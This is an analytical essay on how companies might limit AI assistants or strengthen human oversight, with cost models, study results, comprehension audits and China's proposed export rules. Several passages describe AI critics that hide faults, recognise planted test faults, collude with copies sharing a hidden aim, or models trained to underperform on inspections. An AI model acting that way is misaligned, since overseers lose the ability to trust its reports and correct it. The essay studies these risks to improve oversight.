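How a critic presents its findings can matter as much as how good they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

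Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the web searches and quotations the AI had collected. This evidence alone made them better at judging the sentences the AI had got right and no worse at judging the others. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence made them worse at judging the sentences the AI had got wrong.

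In a later round, the people had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. A company that relies on such help therefore has to keep measuring whether it still works as reviewers improve.

People and AI together made about 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. In the cost model, better oversight has to cut the share of serious faults missed by about 44%, from 60% to a third, before it beats the limit at a loss of 30,000. An overall error rate is a different measure, but the comparison suggests that help of this quality might not be enough, even though nobody was trying to deceive these fact-checkers.

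### Making sure that a person understands

A critic helps a person find faults, but the person may still approve work they don't understand. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman (2023) proposed that an AI should ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

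Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this a preliminary idea and thought developers could start on it at once. An assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password already gives some protection against fraud. He also warned that companies would be under pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down, and that regulators might extend it to jobs that AI could do well alone. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for it.

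The delay depends on how many decisions count as consequential. If an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day and each needs a ten-minute lesson, the lessons take about 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. If only 1% of the decisions need a lesson, the lessons take less than two hours.

People also tire of much smaller interruptions. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes how its writer found it annoying to keep approving commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and gave blanket permission for many common ones. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, from the company where Schulman now works, sets a looser standard, under which a machine should do by itself whatever it can do reliably but should know when to invite oversight.

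Schulman was considering a future where AI systems basically do what people intend, but run companies so much faster than people can that humans lose their say. His proposal relies on the AI to enforce the limit on itself. This restricts the assistant's disposition but not its ability, so an assistant with bad aims could skip the lesson or leave out the important part.

In Bodkin and colleagues' *comprehension audits*, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for up to about 90 minutes. Those people may use an AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design and the code, although nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work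 until they understand it.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a team fails to understand a share *f* of its work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A 99% chance takes 17 audits when *f* is 25% and 90 audits when *f* is 5%. The audits would therefore reveal a general loss of understanding but could easily miss one disastrous change. No AI company has tried them yet.

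Bodkin and colleagues have evidence that reviewers are paying less attention. In prominent open-source AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. Wordier code could explain part of that fall.

### Who checks the helper?

An overseer who can't trust an assistant may have no good reason to trust an AI that helps check it. The two may even be the same model, as with OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer, and copies of one model may fail in the same way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also warns of a circular dependence, in which AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI.

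Suppose, in the cost model, that the overseer alone misses 60% of the most capable assistant's faults, a critic alone misses 30%, and a missed fault costs 30,000. Without a critic, the limited assistant is worth 70.

| How the critic and the overseer work together | Faults missed | Net value of the ablest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both look, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses | 18% | 116 |
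| The overseer stops looking and relies on the critic | 30% | 80 |
| The critic keeps quiet about every fault that the overseer would miss | 60% | −10 |

In the last case the critic is useless. If the overseer had also stopped looking and the critic reported nothing, the company would lose 130 per task.

One reply is to have another AI criticise the critic, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) mentions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests a form of debate in which two copies of a model are rewarded for exposing each other's flaws to a human judge. But neither copy would point out a flaw that both had missed, and copies that shared a hidden aim might not compete at all.

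An AI that helps oversee an assistant needs less trust than the assistant does, because it doesn't need permission to change anything. *LLM Wardens* (2026), for example, describes an AI that watches a person's conversation with another, possibly manipulative, AI. It can send the person private advice but can't block any messages. The person can also check what a helper reports. If it points to a line of code where the program releases the same memory twice, they can look at that line.

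But overseers can't check a warning that the helper never gave. Planting known faults, as CriticGPT's trainers did, would catch a helper that is merely bad at the job. A helper that could recognise the planted faults might report those and keep quiet about real ones. Using an older model as the helper reduces this risk, but an older model may be too weak to find the faults that matter.

### When rivals don't limit theirs

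The cost model assumes that the company pays for every missed fault, but AI companies often don't, because much of the harm would fall on their customers or on strangers. If the company pays only a tenth of a 30,000 loss, the three assistants are worth 97, 131 and 152 to it. It will choose the most capable one, even though that assistant's net value to everyone combined is −10.

Competition makes this worse. If only one company limits its assistant, it may lose customers to a rival with a more capable one. The limit then doesn't prevent the harm, because those customers use the rival's unlimited assistant instead. A public statement on frontier AI, reproduced in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Its supporters included the heads of Anthropic and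 Safe Superintelligence.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing is different from limiting an AI's abilities, but the same argument applies to both, since a developer gives up more by holding back when its competitors don't.

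One unrestricted open-weight model of similar ability can undo most of the benefit of a limit meant to prevent misuse. This argument against limits is weaker for an assistant that a company uses internally. If a laboratory limits the AI that works on its own monitoring software, the limit protects that laboratory whatever its rivals do, though it may slow the laboratory's research.

Competition also discourages companies from strengthening the overseer. Review takes time, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* predicts that economic incentives will favour weaker oversight. Some kinds of oversight are useful to developers, though. Developers at OpenAI want a reviewer that finds their bugs, but a 90-minute oral examination gives them nothing they want. Bodkin and colleagues respond that companies also have a competitive interest in understanding their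 own products, but think the best protection would be requirements that bind every competitor.

### China's proposed export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the bans would cover some AI technology for generating malicious code that evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some technology for finding software flaws with AI would need only a licence. Anthropic similarly let users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not write exploits.

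In November Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported that the latest models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had less ability in cyber offense and more in cyber defense. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, so users can't download and modify the full version.

The timing suggests that the proposal encouraged these changes, but the proposal can't fully explain them. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to October and Tencent's Hy4 to early November. Training a large model takes longer than a few weeks, so Moonshot must have removed cyber-related material from its training data before anyone could read the draft. It may have expected such rules, or shared the worry about misuse that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expressed in November.

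The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson cited preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control as reasons for the rules. But none of the reported thresholds depends on what an overseer can check. For example, a company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model was trained on what China classes as important data and either had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten. The rules would limit who may have the technology, and a Chinese company could still use the full version at home.

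Technology that is already public, including through open-source release, is also exempt. If the exemption covers new releases too, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model, the kind of release that leaves a developer with the least control.

The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). However, companies already have to register certain transfers abroad, such as selling or licensing a listed technology, before making them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier draft of the catalogue with such a requirement, and interprets the requirement as a way for the government to collect data before it settles the final list.

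### Checking a rival's limit

A company would lose less by limiting its assistant if it knew that its rivals were doing the same. An inspector checking a rival's misuse limit has to measure what the rival's assistant can do, and checking an overseer-relative limit, *a* ≤ *o* + *m*, requires measuring the rival's overseers as well. A comprehension audit could help measure the overseers, but measuring the assistant is already difficult.

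One problem is that a model's ability depends on the software around it. Import AI (2026) reports results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI can improve a small open-weight model through further training. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% inside Locus, a research system built by the company Intology. Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 41.8%. An inspector who tested Opus 5 alone would have rated it well below Fable 5, and a rival could pass such an inspection and add the software afterwards.

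A rival could also show the inspector one model and use another internally, or train the model to underperform on the test. If the weights are open, anyone can test the model, but the rival's customers can retrain it after the test.

Inspectors who work inside a company for months would have a better chance. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, although neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work. These inspectors could still miss a secret project, but Bodkin and colleagues think hiding one would be hard at the frontier, because it would need a lot of computing power and companies track who uses it. A binding agreement between rival countries would be harder to reach, because the same access would probably expose commercial and military secrets.

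### Which to do first

A limit gives the company time to find out how good its overseers are. Suppose the company thinks they are equally likely to miss 20% or 100% of the most capable assistant's serious faults, and each missed fault costs 30,000. Starting with that assistant yields either 110 or −130 per task, for an average of −10. Starting with the limited assistant yields 70 per task while the company plants faults to measure what share the overseers miss. It can then switch to the most capable assistant if they miss only 20%, and keep the limit otherwise, for an average of 90 per task from then on. This is the best argument for limiting first, and it is most persuasive when a disaster would be irreversible and the company can lift the limit quickly, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's classifiers.

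When an assistant's faults would do serious but repairable damage, it makes more sense to strengthen the overseer first. A limit makes the assistant less useful on every task, including the 99% without a serious fault, and the loss grows as the best assistants improve. Better oversight also catches ordinary mistakes, and it works on assistants from developers who refuse to limit theirs. A limit on finding security flaws could also weaken oversight.

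Limiting the assistant and strengthening oversight together can be better than doing either alone. Suppose better oversight cuts the share of faults missed to 10% at gap 1 and 20% at gap 2, and a missed fault costs 50,000. The most capable assistant is then worth 70 and the middle one 90, before the cost of the extra oversight, while the most limited assistant with ordinary oversight is worth 50. The company should choose the middle one if the extra oversight costs less than 40 per task.

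A company can also use both measures, each for different domains and roles, and this seems the most practical choice for most companies. It could leave exploit writing and details of its monitoring systems out of what the working assistant learns, and have a more capable critic look for flaws, with permission to read the code but not to change it.
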